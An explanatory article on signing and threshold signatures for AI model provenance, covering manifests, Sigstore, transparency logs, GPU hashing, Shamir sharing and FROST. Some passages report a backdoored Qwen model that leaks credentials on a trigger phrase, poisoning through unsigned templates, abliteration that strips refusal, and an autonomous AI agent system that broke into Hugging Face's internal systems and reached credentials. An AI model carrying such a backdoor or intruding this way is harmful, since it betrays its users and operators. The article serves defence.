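# Threshold signing and provenance for AI models, datasets and outputs

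## What a signature can and cannot show about an AI model, dataset or output

The provenance of an AI model, a dataset or an AI-generated text or image is a record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. When a company uploads a model to a hosting site, strangers download it and some of them upload altered versions, so a business may end up running a copy without knowing whose it is. Digital signatures are the usual tool for making provenance records that outsiders can check. The signer makes a signature with a secret number, called a private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public number. The check fails if the signed content has changed. In threshold signing, several people or devices each hold a piece of the private key, and a set number of them must act together to sign.

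Software companies have signed their programs for decades, and the practice has recently spread to AI. In 2025 Google, working with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a library for signing model files.

Suppose a developer trains a model to produce text and images. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Such a model is called open-weight. The developer also publishes a document describing the training data, and it sells outputs from the model running on its own servers. It could sign the weights, the document and every output, and the three kinds of signature would support different conclusions.

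### Hashes, keys, certificates, timestamps and revocation

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns any file, from a one-line note to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits. Flipping a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a blind search would take about 2^128 attempts.

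A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. If the owner generates the pair properly, nobody can feasibly compute *sk* from *pk*.

To sign a file, the owner computes its hash *h* and then uses a secret key *sk* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *h*). Anyone who has the file, σ and the owner's public key *pk* can recompute *h* and run Verify(*pk*, *h*, σ), which returns "accept" or "reject". Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly make a σ that Verify accepts for a hash the owner hasn't signed.

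A public key is only a number, so the person checking a signature needs some way to learn whose key it is. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities. The checking software has a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

Trust then depends on the certificate authorities' own keys, which can be weak. In October 2026 a researcher told Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that anyone could compute the private keys of eight certificates belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra from the public certificates alone. According to the firm Kudelski Security, the researcher proved it by signing a short message with each key. An attacker could have used those keys to issue a certificate for any website, and software that trusted the affected certificate chain would have accepted it, though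 nobody has confirmed an attack.

A signature carries no reliable date, since signers can set their clocks to any time. To create a trusted timestamp, an independent service receives the hash of the signature, adds the current time and signs the two together. This shows that the signature existed by then.

Revocation is an announcement that software should stop accepting a key or certificate, usually because someone may have stolen it. If signatures carry trusted timestamps, a verifier can keep accepting those made before the theft. Without them, a verifier cannot tell an old legitimate signature from a new one that the thief has backdated.

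Revoking a signing certificate also inconveniences honest users. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that malware spread through TanStack, a set of open-source programming libraries, and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Those employees had access to code repositories containing the signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps. OpenAI issued new certificates and scheduled the old ones for revocation on 12 June 2026. After that date, macOS would block new downloads and launches of any app signed with the old certificate, so even Mac users with genuine copies had to update. OpenAI had already replaced its macOS certificates in April, after the automated workflow that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of the Axios library.

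Revocation only works on software that checks for it. eMudhra revoked its eight certificates the day after the report, but Kudelski Security warns that many programs ignore revocation data and stay exposed until someone updates them. One of these is curl, the download tool built into macOS.

### Who could lie or fail

Several people, including the developer who publishes it, can compromise a model or its documentation between the training run and a user's computer. The developer may leave an embarrassing dataset out of the documentation or list its data wrongly through carelessness.

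A hosting site may serve a file that the developer never made, most likely because someone has abused the site. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports a case from 29 October 2026 in which researchers found a tampered build of the editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on Open VSX, a marketplace for such extensions. The attackers had put their own code in front of what looks like the ordinary extension. As soon as the editor loaded the file, that code added the attackers' login key to the user's machine and opened a tunnel to their server. Cursor, a code editor whose users rely on Open VSX, said that Anthropic had not developed the bad version, and that it was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Checking the file against a signature from Anthropic would have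 exposed the added code, unless the attackers also had Anthropic's signing key.

Other people repackage a model, which means uploading one that somebody else has published, either altered or bundled with other files. Most do this for good reasons, but some don't, and a few only pretend to have the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) describes an upload to Hugging Face, a hosting site for models, that imitated Privacy Filter, an open-weight OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. The impostors copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows machines.

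The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the fake repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated those numbers, which is easy to do, to make the upload look trustworthy. They could not have forged OpenAI's signature without its signing key. Six more uploads contained a similar script, and several were named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

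An insider is harder to deal with, because an insider can get a bad file signed through the proper process. The insider may be an employee, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's machine or the company's build system. In the TanStack attack, the attackers stole the publishing token from the project's automated build process as the token was created, without stealing any maintainer's password. A signature from a compromised build process will pass every check.

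An honest key holder may still sign under threat, force or legal order. Sign(*sk*, *h*) gives a valid signature whether or not the signer had a choice. Splitting the key among several holders is one defence against both coercion and dishonest insiders, since no single person can then sign alone.

### Unchanged, vouched for, true

A valid signature shows that the bytes are unchanged since someone signed them. If the key is still in the right hands and the certificate is sound, it also shows that the named party vouched for them. It does not show that what the party says about them is true. People tend to confuse these three claims when they call a model "signed" or "verified".

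If our developer signs a false statement that its training data contains no medical records, the signature still verifies. The signature is still useful because the developer can't easily deny later that it made the statement, and a regulator or customer can hold it responsible. Similarly, if the developer's service signs an answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug, the customer can prove that the answer came from the service and wasn't altered on the way, but the signature doesn't show whether the dose is correct. Content Credentials, the signed records that some cameras and AI services attach to media files, have the same limit.

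Google's 2025 announcement slightly overstates what a signature shows. It describes three stages in building an AI application, in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third puts it into a product. Models pass between stages through hosting sites, and somebody can tamper with them at each handover. Google argues that if the developer signs the model during training and everyone checks the signature before use, each user can trust the model, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Even under that assumption, the developer could be lying, or could have trained the model in good faith on data that someone else had poisoned. The user can safely conclude only that this is the model the developer made.

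Signatures are useful even though they can't settle whether a developer is truthful. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, advises companies to confirm where a model came from before testing it, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. If a bank spends a month testing a model, the results apply only to the exact file it tested, and the bank needs a hash or a signature to know that the copy on its servers is that file.

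### A backdoored model that its makers could have signed

A demonstration from October 2026 illustrates the difference between the claims. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security firm ProjectDiscovery, describes hiding a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the firm used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. It then ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery's researchers think almost nothing companies run today would detect such a model.

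ProjectDiscovery could also have signed the altered model. Generating a key pair takes a moment and needs nobody's permission. The firm would hash the altered weights, sign the hash, and publish the signature and its public key next to the model. Anyone who then verified the model would correctly get "accept", because the bytes would be the ones ProjectDiscovery had signed. A real attacker could do the same under an invented name.

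Now suppose that Alibaba had signed its original release and that a user's software accepts only Alibaba's signature. The software hashes the altered weights, gets a different hash from the one Alibaba signed, and rejects the file. No other signature check would expose the change, though comparing the hash with one posted on Alibaba's website would also work if nobody had tampered with the website. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, and even a change that small produces a completely different hash.

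Checking a model against the original developer's key rejects honest modifications along with malicious ones. ProjectDiscovery considers abliterated models the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking what is inside. Abliterating a model means finding the direction in its weights that carries refusal and subtracting it, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise turn down. Someone who wants an abliterated Qwen already knows that Alibaba didn't make it, so they learn nothing from a failed check against Alibaba's key. They need either a signature from the editor and some reason to trust that editor, or a chain of signed records leading from the original to the edited copy.

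The alternative is to search the model itself for backdoors. In February 2026 Microsoft released research towards a scanner that would do this for open-weight language models at scale. This is hard because a backdoored model behaves normally except under specific conditions. But a working scanner could catch a backdoor that was already in the model when the original developer signed it, which a signature check cannot detect.

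### Why a missing signature tells so little

A signature from an unknown key means little, but a missing signature can be a warning sign, and it is a stronger one when more honest publishers sign. Suppose a share *p* of the models on a hosting site are malicious, a share *s* of honest publishers sign, and attackers never sign. The chance that an unsigned model is malicious is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)).

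Suppose, for illustration, that *p* = 1%. If 5% of honest publishers sign, finding no signature raises the chance of malice from 1% to about 1.05%. If 95% sign, the chance rises to about 17%. So while few publishers sign, a user who refuses every unsigned model will reject many good models and avoid few bad ones. But if a developer is known to sign everything it releases, an unsigned copy of its model is suspicious, because anyone can delete a signature.

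Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. That is a fair description because, although nobody has shown that the file is bad, there is no way to show that it is the one the developer published.

How useful a signature is to our developer's users therefore depends on who holds the key, what they sign, and who checks the signature. Someone who steals the key or coerces its holder can produce signatures as valid as any other. A signature on the weights alone would not have covered the harmful script in the fake Privacy Filter. Google wants signatures checked at every handover, when someone uploads the model to a hosting site, when a company picks it for a product, and when another team uses it as the starting point for further training.

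## Signing the files of a model

A published model is usually a folder containing one or more large files of weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into the numbers a model works on), perhaps some scripts, and a description. An attacker can do harm through any of these, as the script in the fake Privacy Filter did. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, has a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format two months after the signing library from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer reached its first stable version.

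### One signature over a list of hashes

An OMS signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files with their hashes. To sign, the publisher's software does the following:

1. It hashes every file, by default with SHA-256.
2. It writes the manifest *M* = {(*p*₁, *h*₁), …, (*p*ₙ, *h*ₙ)}, which pairs each file's path *p* with its hash *h*.
3. It hashes the manifest and signs the result, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*M*)).
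4. It saves *M*, σ and whatever a stranger needs for checking σ in one small file beside the model.

Signing does not change the model's files. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the notes to a later release by the open-source project that maintains the library, gives the order of the checks that a user's software makes. The software first checks that σ is a valid signature on *M*. It then hashes the user's own copy of the files, builds a second manifest *M*′, and accepts the model only if *M*′ = *M*.

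Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let users mix files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Someone could pair the weights from our developer's March release with the tokenizer from June, and both files would verify even though they were not meant to work together. If the publisher signed the whole model as a single block, correcting one line of the configuration file would mean re-signing and redistributing everything. With a manifest, the publisher replaces one hash, signs the new list and uploads two small files.

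### A model with three files

Suppose our developer's model has only three files. The signed manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 3a7f… |
| tokenizer.json | c21e… |
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 90bd… |

A user downloads a copy that somebody may have tampered with on the way.

| What happened to the copy | What the user's software finds | Result |
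|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three matching lines and a valid signature | Accept |
| Someone changed one weight | model.safetensors now hashes to e4c8… | Reject |
| Someone added loader.py | A fourth line that the signed list lacks | Reject |
| Someone deleted config.json | Only two lines | Reject |
| Someone changed a weight and corrected the manifest to match | The lists agree, but σ no longer fits the manifest | Reject |
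| Someone did the same and signed the new manifest with their own key | The lists agree and the signature is valid, but the signer is a stranger | Depends on whether the user said whose signature to expect |

Red Hat signed Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, an open-weight language model from IBM, then deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The check failed with the message "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature was still valid and only the list of files had changed.

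### Files that a signature can miss

The publisher decides which files go on the list. Sigstore's *model_signing* library skips the bookkeeping files of Git, a version-control system. Its documentation shows how to skip others, such as README.md, which describes the model. If the publisher leaves README.md out, they can fix a typo in it without signing again, but anyone can also change its licence terms or safety warnings without invalidating the signature.

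Attackers can change how a model behaves by altering files that its publisher left unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. The researchers tested it against a common arrangement in which the publisher signs some files, such as the weights, but not the templates. Signing the entire release and checking all of it when the model runs would have stopped the attack. The researchers believe publishers on open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

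NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills as whole folders. A skill contains instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that a reviewer has to consider the entire folder.

### Bare keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS fixes the format of the manifest and leaves the choice of key to the publisher.

| Option | What the publisher must protect | What the user must already have |
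|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key, for as long as it is in use | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key, until the certificate expires | A certificate authority to trust, or the publisher's own certificate |
| Sigstore | A login account | The account name, the login provider, and Sigstore's own root keys |

A bare key is the simplest choice, but the publisher has to get the public key to users by a route that attackers don't control. The publisher also has no standard way to tell users to stop trusting the key. A certificate adds a name and an expiry date. NVIDIA signs with a certificate and tells users to download it from the service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or who compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice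 the change.

The Sigstore project runs a free signing service, also called Sigstore, that needs no long-lived private key. When an engineer at our developer runs the signing command, it opens a login page where she signs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The login provider returns a token, a short signed message confirming that she controls the account. Her computer generates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account name and the provider.

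The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signer's computer signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key, which it never wrote to disk. An automated build system can sign the same way under its own identity, so the certificate can name a particular release process instead of a person.

The certificate has expired by the time a user checks the signature, but Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the log entry carries a signed timestamp, so the user's software can confirm that the signature was made during the short period when the certificate was valid. Nobody has to revoke anything, because a stolen copy of an expired certificate is useless and the private key no longer exists.

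The login becomes the weak point. Fulcio accepts a valid token as proof of identity, so a thief who takes over the engineer's account can obtain a certificate in her name. To make this detectable, Fulcio must publish every certificate in its own log, and users' software must refuse any certificate missing from it. Users also depend on Sigstore's root keys, which five people from different companies and academic institutions look after. Signing also reduces privacy, because the signer's account name goes into a permanent public record. A company that wants to avoid this can run a private copy of Sigstore.

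### How a log proves that it contains an entry

A log with a billion entries would be useless if every user had to download it to look for one line. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. Take a log with four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and write H(*x*, *y*) for the hash of two values joined together. The operator computes

- a hash of each entry: H(*a*), H(*b*), H(*c*), H(*d*)
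- a hash of each pair: *N*₁ = H(H(*a*), H(*b*)) and *N*₂ = H(H(*c*), H(*d*))
- the root: *R*₄ = H(*N*₁, *N*₂)

and signs *R*₄ along with the time.

Suppose *c* is the entry for our developer's model. To prove that the log contains it, the operator supplies only H(*d*) and *N*₁. The user's software hashes *c*, combines the result with H(*d*) to get *N*₂, combines that with *N*₁, and compares the answer with the signed root. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so for a log with a billion entries it contains about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

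The same structure shows whether the operator has rewritten old entries. If four more entries arrive, the new root is *R*₈ = H(*R*₄, *N*₃), where *N*₃ covers the four new entries. Anyone who kept *R*₄ can ask for *N*₃, recompute *R*₈ and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends storing the proof of inclusion beside the model, with the certificate, so that users can check the proof years later. The proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not whether the account's owner approved it. Publishers who want to catch signatures made without their approval have to watch the log for their own names, because Fulcio doesn't do it for them.

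### The identity the verifier must supply

The last row of the table of tampered copies is still unresolved. An impostor's Sigstore signature is valid and even appears in the log, just as a signature by ProjectDiscovery on its backdoored model would have been valid. The library therefore requires users to name the signer they expect when they verify a signature. Signing has default settings, but the documentation offers none for verification because no sensible ones exist.

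For Sigstore this means giving both an account name and a login provider, because the same name can belong to different people at different providers, and a careless provider might let someone register a name that isn't theirs. IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives the expected identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, from IBM's own login service. The page also spells the address entirely in lower case, and a program that does a case-sensitive comparison would accept only one of the two spellings.

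The user has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the model's download page. If the people behind the fake Privacy Filter had signed their upload and put a plausible account name on its page, the check would have succeeded for any user who copied that name into the command. A company could avoid this by checking every download against its own list of publishers and their identities. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks model signatures inside Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers.

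### What hashing costs

Making or checking a signature takes milliseconds, whatever the size of the model. Hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size because every byte must be hashed, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation describes hashing as likely to be the slowest step. By default, the library hashes each file as a whole. Publishers can instead have it split files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which is much faster for large files but makes the manifest longer.

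Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a 64-core processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, hashing 100 GB would take about five minutes. That is a small delay for somebody who checks a model once after downloading it, since downloading 100 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes more than 13 minutes. It matters more to a company that starts new servers all day and wants to check the model each time it loads.

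Sentry moves the hashing onto the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree like the one in a transparency log. GPU software scatters a model's layers around memory, so Gan and Ghodsi built three versions:

- One copies all the layers into a single stretch of memory first. This doubles the memory the model needs.
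- One hashes each layer separately, which gives a publisher hashes for individual layers but runs slowest.
- One reads the layers where they lie. It was fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

The version that reads layers in place was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on the main processor. The top figure comes from SHA3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, the OMS default, the gain was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all three versions on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. A data-centre GPU reached a speedup of 52 times on GPT2-XL.

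A Merkle root differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of a file, so a user can't check a Sentry result against an ordinary OMS manifest. The publisher would have to sign the Merkle root as well.

Sentry also handles datasets. Training software shuffles the examples, and an ordinary hash changes with their order, so Sentry hashes each example separately and adds the results. The hash of a dataset {*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ} is Σ *h*(*m*ᵢ) mod *q*, which is the same in any order. Sentry keeps a running total as batches arrive and compares it with the signed value at the end. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, checking took 13% of the data-loading time, compared with 41% for a version on the main processor.

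*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel, 2025) estimates that a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. Its estimates are rough and don't quite agree with each other. It also estimates that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, which is about a minute per 100 GB. It claims a GPU needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but that can only apply to data already in the GPU's memory. At the paper's own figure of 32 GB per second for the connection to the GPU, transferring 100 GB takes about three seconds.

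The paper's other argument for hashing on the GPU is security. If the main processor checks the files and then sends them on, someone with access to the machine can change the weights after the check and before the model runs. Hashing the weights on the GPU that will run them closes most of that gap, though the hardware a GPU would need to prove it had done the check was not yet available when the paper was written.

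### Who signs and who checks

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which marks them with a "Signed" badge. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, has the badge. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a user needs information from Meta to check whether they match Meta's originals.

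Checking a signature is less convenient than signing. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloads with a list of checksums, which catches damaged files. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate six-step process, from finding which version of the model the software uses to running the command by hand. Customers can easily assume that the automatic comparison is enough.

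IBM still labels its signing of Granite models experimental, and the library's own listing gave its status as "alpha" in October 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each uploaded model under the uploader's account. Authors don't have to do anything extra, so this approach could spread quickly, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the file.

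Nobody seems to have published a good count for 2025 or 2026 of how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures. The nearest evidence is older. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) tracks signing over time on Hugging Face and two other registries, and cites a 2023 study that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face. Another study from the same year found that only 0.1% of packages on NPM and 0.5% on PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code, had signed releases on GitHub. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of trust evidence in package registries, still cites Schorlemmer et al. for signing rates.

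Even a full count of signed models would overstate the protection signing provides. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own machines mostly use quantized (compressed) copies, which the original publisher's signature doesn't cover.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system entered part of the company's internal systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and it checked its own published software and found it clean. At the time of the disclosure, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

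The statement may well be right, but outsiders had little way to check it. The site shows hashes for its files, but they come from the same company, so a matching download shows only that the site is consistent with itself. People who had kept a copy of a model from before July could compare it with the current version, which helps with popular models but hardly at all with obscure ones.

If publishers had signed their models, anyone could have downloaded a file after the intrusion and checked it without relying on Hugging Face. For a signed Granite model, the user would run IBM's command on a fresh copy. A pass would be positive evidence that the file was the one IBM signed, whereas a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how good the host's records are and how far its investigation has got. A failure would give the user evidence to report to IBM and Hugging Face.

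Such checks would still miss some attacks. Besides deleting signatures, an intruder could replace a model with an older release that has a known flaw, and its signature would still verify. The date in the log would reveal the swap to a user who knew that a newer version existed. Signatures also cannot show which private data an intruder has read.

Signatures made by the host would have been weaker evidence. In the Kaggle arrangement, the site itself confirms each uploader's identity to Sigstore, so an intruder who controlled that part of the site could obtain valid certificates in any uploader's name. Each certificate would leave an entry in the public log, where a publisher who was watching could spot a signature it never made. When the publisher signs before uploading, under a login that the host doesn't run, an intruder at the host couldn't produce a valid signature in the publisher's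 name.

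## Splitting a signing key among several holders

When a publisher signs its own models, it doesn't have to trust the host, but its users still have to trust whoever controls the signing key. Malware on one engineer's laptop could let an attacker sign a backdoored model in the publisher's name. Our developer could reduce this risk by splitting the key among five holders so that signing takes any three of them.

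There are two ways to require three of five key holders to approve a model. In a t-of-n signature check, each holder has a complete key pair, and the user's software accepts the model if at least three signatures are valid. In a threshold signature scheme, the holders have shares of a single private key, and any three can use their shares to make one ordinary-looking signature without anyone putting the whole key together.

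### Counting signatures or combining them

A t-of-n check can be built from ordinary signatures. Boneh and Komlo describe the simplest version in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. Every signer generates a key pair, the group's public key is the list of all *n* public keys, and the group's signature is *t* ordinary signatures placed end to end. Bitcoin's multi-signature transactions work this way, and so do many software updates. The Update Framework, a specification for securing updates, requires support for roles with several keys and a threshold, so that a thief with one key can do little damage. Sigstore applies the same idea to its own root keys, with five key holders who each have a hardware key. By default, three of the five must sign a change.

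The user's software has to count signers correctly, and a Go library that implements The Update Framework once failed to. One key could appear in the list under several identifiers, and the library counted each identifier as a separate signer. Fuchsia, a Google operating system, keeps a fix for the bug in its copy of the code. In the test that accompanies the fix, the threshold is two, and an attacker who has stolen only Alice's key could meet it. Alice could also cheat by persuading Bob, the other key holder, to approve a list that names her key more than once. The comments in the fix call this kind of check a "threshold signature", as software engineers often do, although each signer has a separate key.

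In a true threshold scheme, the key holders enforce the threshold, and the verifier doesn't count signatures. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) compares this with multi-signature cryptocurrency accounts, where a program on the blockchain counts the signatures. It explains that a transaction with a threshold signature looks the same as one that a single person signed.

The sizes in this table are for a 3-of-5 rule with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm with 64-byte signatures and 32-byte public keys.

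| | t-of-n signature check | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of signatures | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Public keys the user needs | Five, 160 bytes in all | One, 32 bytes |
| What outsiders learn | The values of *t* and *n*, and which holders signed | Nothing about the group |
| Finding out later who signed | Anyone can read it from the signatures | Only the group's own records can show it |
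| Replacing a key holder | Every user needs a new list of keys | The holders make new shares and the public key stays the same |
| Existing verifiers | Must know how to count signatures | Work unchanged if they accept the algorithm |

Signature size hardly matters for a model, because an extra 128 bytes is negligible in a 100 GB download. It could matter to a developer that signs every short answer it sells.

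Whether to hide the signers is a harder choice. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a company that splits its web server's key among several machines. If signatures revealed *t*, attackers would know how many machines they had to break into, and if signatures revealed the signers, attackers would know which machines were online. A bank that needs three of five executives to approve a transfer has the opposite need, because after a fraud it wants to know which three approved. A model release is more like the bank transfer. If a signed model turns out to contain a backdoor, investigators can use a t-of-n check to see whose keys to examine, but with a standard threshold signature they have only whatever logs the group kept. Boneh and Komlo also designed a hybrid in which only someone with a tracing key can identify the signers.

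Changing the group is easier with a threshold signature because holders can replace their shares without changing the public key. Users don't have to do anything when an executive leaves. But the old shares still work, so three former holders who kept theirs could make valid signatures that users couldn't tell from legitimate ones. With a t-of-n check, the publisher can remove a former holder's key from the list, and software that has received the new list will stop counting that key's signatures.

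Existing software can verify a threshold signature only if it accepts the signature's algorithm. FROST, a widely studied threshold scheme, produces Schnorr signatures. Ed25519 is a Schnorr scheme, so any standard Ed25519 verifier can check FROST signatures made for Ed25519. Sigstore's software supports several algorithms, but Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that a key on the common P-256 curve is an ECDSA key by default. FROST can also use P-256, but it still produces Schnorr signatures there, so a verifier expecting ECDSA would reject them.

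Splitting a key would do little to protect a publisher that uses Sigstore's login-based signing, because a thief would go after the account. Such a publisher needs its login provider or build system to require approval from several people.

### Shamir secret sharing

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret. It takes two points to determine a straight line. To split a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it, a dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line.

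Take a secret of 5 and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 8, holder 2 receives f(2) = 11 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 14.

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by numbers called Lagrange weights and add the results. The weight for holder *i* is the product of *j* / (*j* − *i*) over every other holder *j* who takes part. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 · 9 = 18 = 1. So

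- λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3 · 9 = 27 = 10
- λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −9 = 8
- 10 · 8 + 8 · 14 = 192 = 5 (mod 17)

The weights depend only on who takes part. Holders 1 and 2 would use 2 and 16, and would also get 5.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. She knows the line passes through the point (1, 8), but each of the 17 possible secrets gives exactly one line through that point, and all of them are equally likely. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer adds a random x² term, so two points are no longer enough. In general, a *t*-of-*n* rule uses a polynomial with highest power *t* − 1.

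The free operating systems Debian and Tails both use Shamir's method to protect signing keys. Debian backs up the key that signs its software archive as five shares, any three of which can recover it. An automatic system signs with the complete key, so the shares protect only the backup. In Tails, which is designed for privacy, no individual holds the primary signing key in usable form, and the developers use it only on a computer with no network connection, according to the project's *OpenPGP keys*. Developers also have signing subkeys on their own smartcards.

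When Debian or Tails needs its split key, somebody has to reassemble it on one machine, so neither arrangement is a threshold signature scheme. Malware on that machine could copy the key.

### FROST, round by round

FROST lets the holders sign without reassembling the key. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies it in full. The Internet Research Task Force published the document for information, not as a formal standard.

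FROST uses a public starting point *B* on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply *B* by a number *x* to get another point, *x*·*B*, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *x*·*B* to *x*. Points can also be added, and *x*·*B* + *y*·*B* = (*x* + *y*)·*B*. The private key is a number *s*, and the public key is the point *pk* = *s*·*B*.

A single person makes a Schnorr signature on a message *m* as follows:

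1. Pick a random number *r*, called a nonce, and compute *R* = *r*·*B*.
2. Compute the challenge *c* = H(*R*, *pk*, *m*), a hash converted to a number.
3. Compute *z* = *r* + *c*·*s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

The verifier recomputes *c* and checks that *z*·*B* = *R* + *c*·*pk*. The signature doesn't reveal *s*, because the random *r* masks *c*·*s*. If the secret *s* is 5, the nonce *r* is 8 and the challenge *c* is 6, then *z* is 8 + 6 · 5 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17.

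FROST splits both *s* and *r* among the signers. It needs a coordinator to pass messages between them, but the coordinator does not have to be trusted with secrets.

In round one, each participating holder *i* picks two random nonces, a hiding nonce *d*ᵢ and a binding nonce *e*ᵢ. The holder keeps both secret and sends the coordinator the commitments *D*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ·*B* and *E*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ·*B*.

**Round two: signature shares.** The coordinator sends every signer the message *m* and the list *L* of everyone's commitments. Each signer then computes

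- a binding factor for every signer, ρᵢ = H₁(*pk*, *m*, *L*, *i*)
- the group's commitment, *R* = Σ (*D*ᵢ + ρᵢ·*E*ᵢ)
- the challenge, *c* = H₂(*R*, *pk*, *m*)
- their own signature share, *z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + ρᵢ*e*ᵢ + λᵢ*s*ᵢ*c*

where *s*ᵢ is the holder's share of the key and λᵢ is the Lagrange weight. H₁ and H₂ are separate hash functions. The specification hashes *m* and *L* down to a fixed length before it feeds them into H₁.

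**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the signature shares to get *z* = Σ *z*ᵢ and publishes (*R*, *z*).

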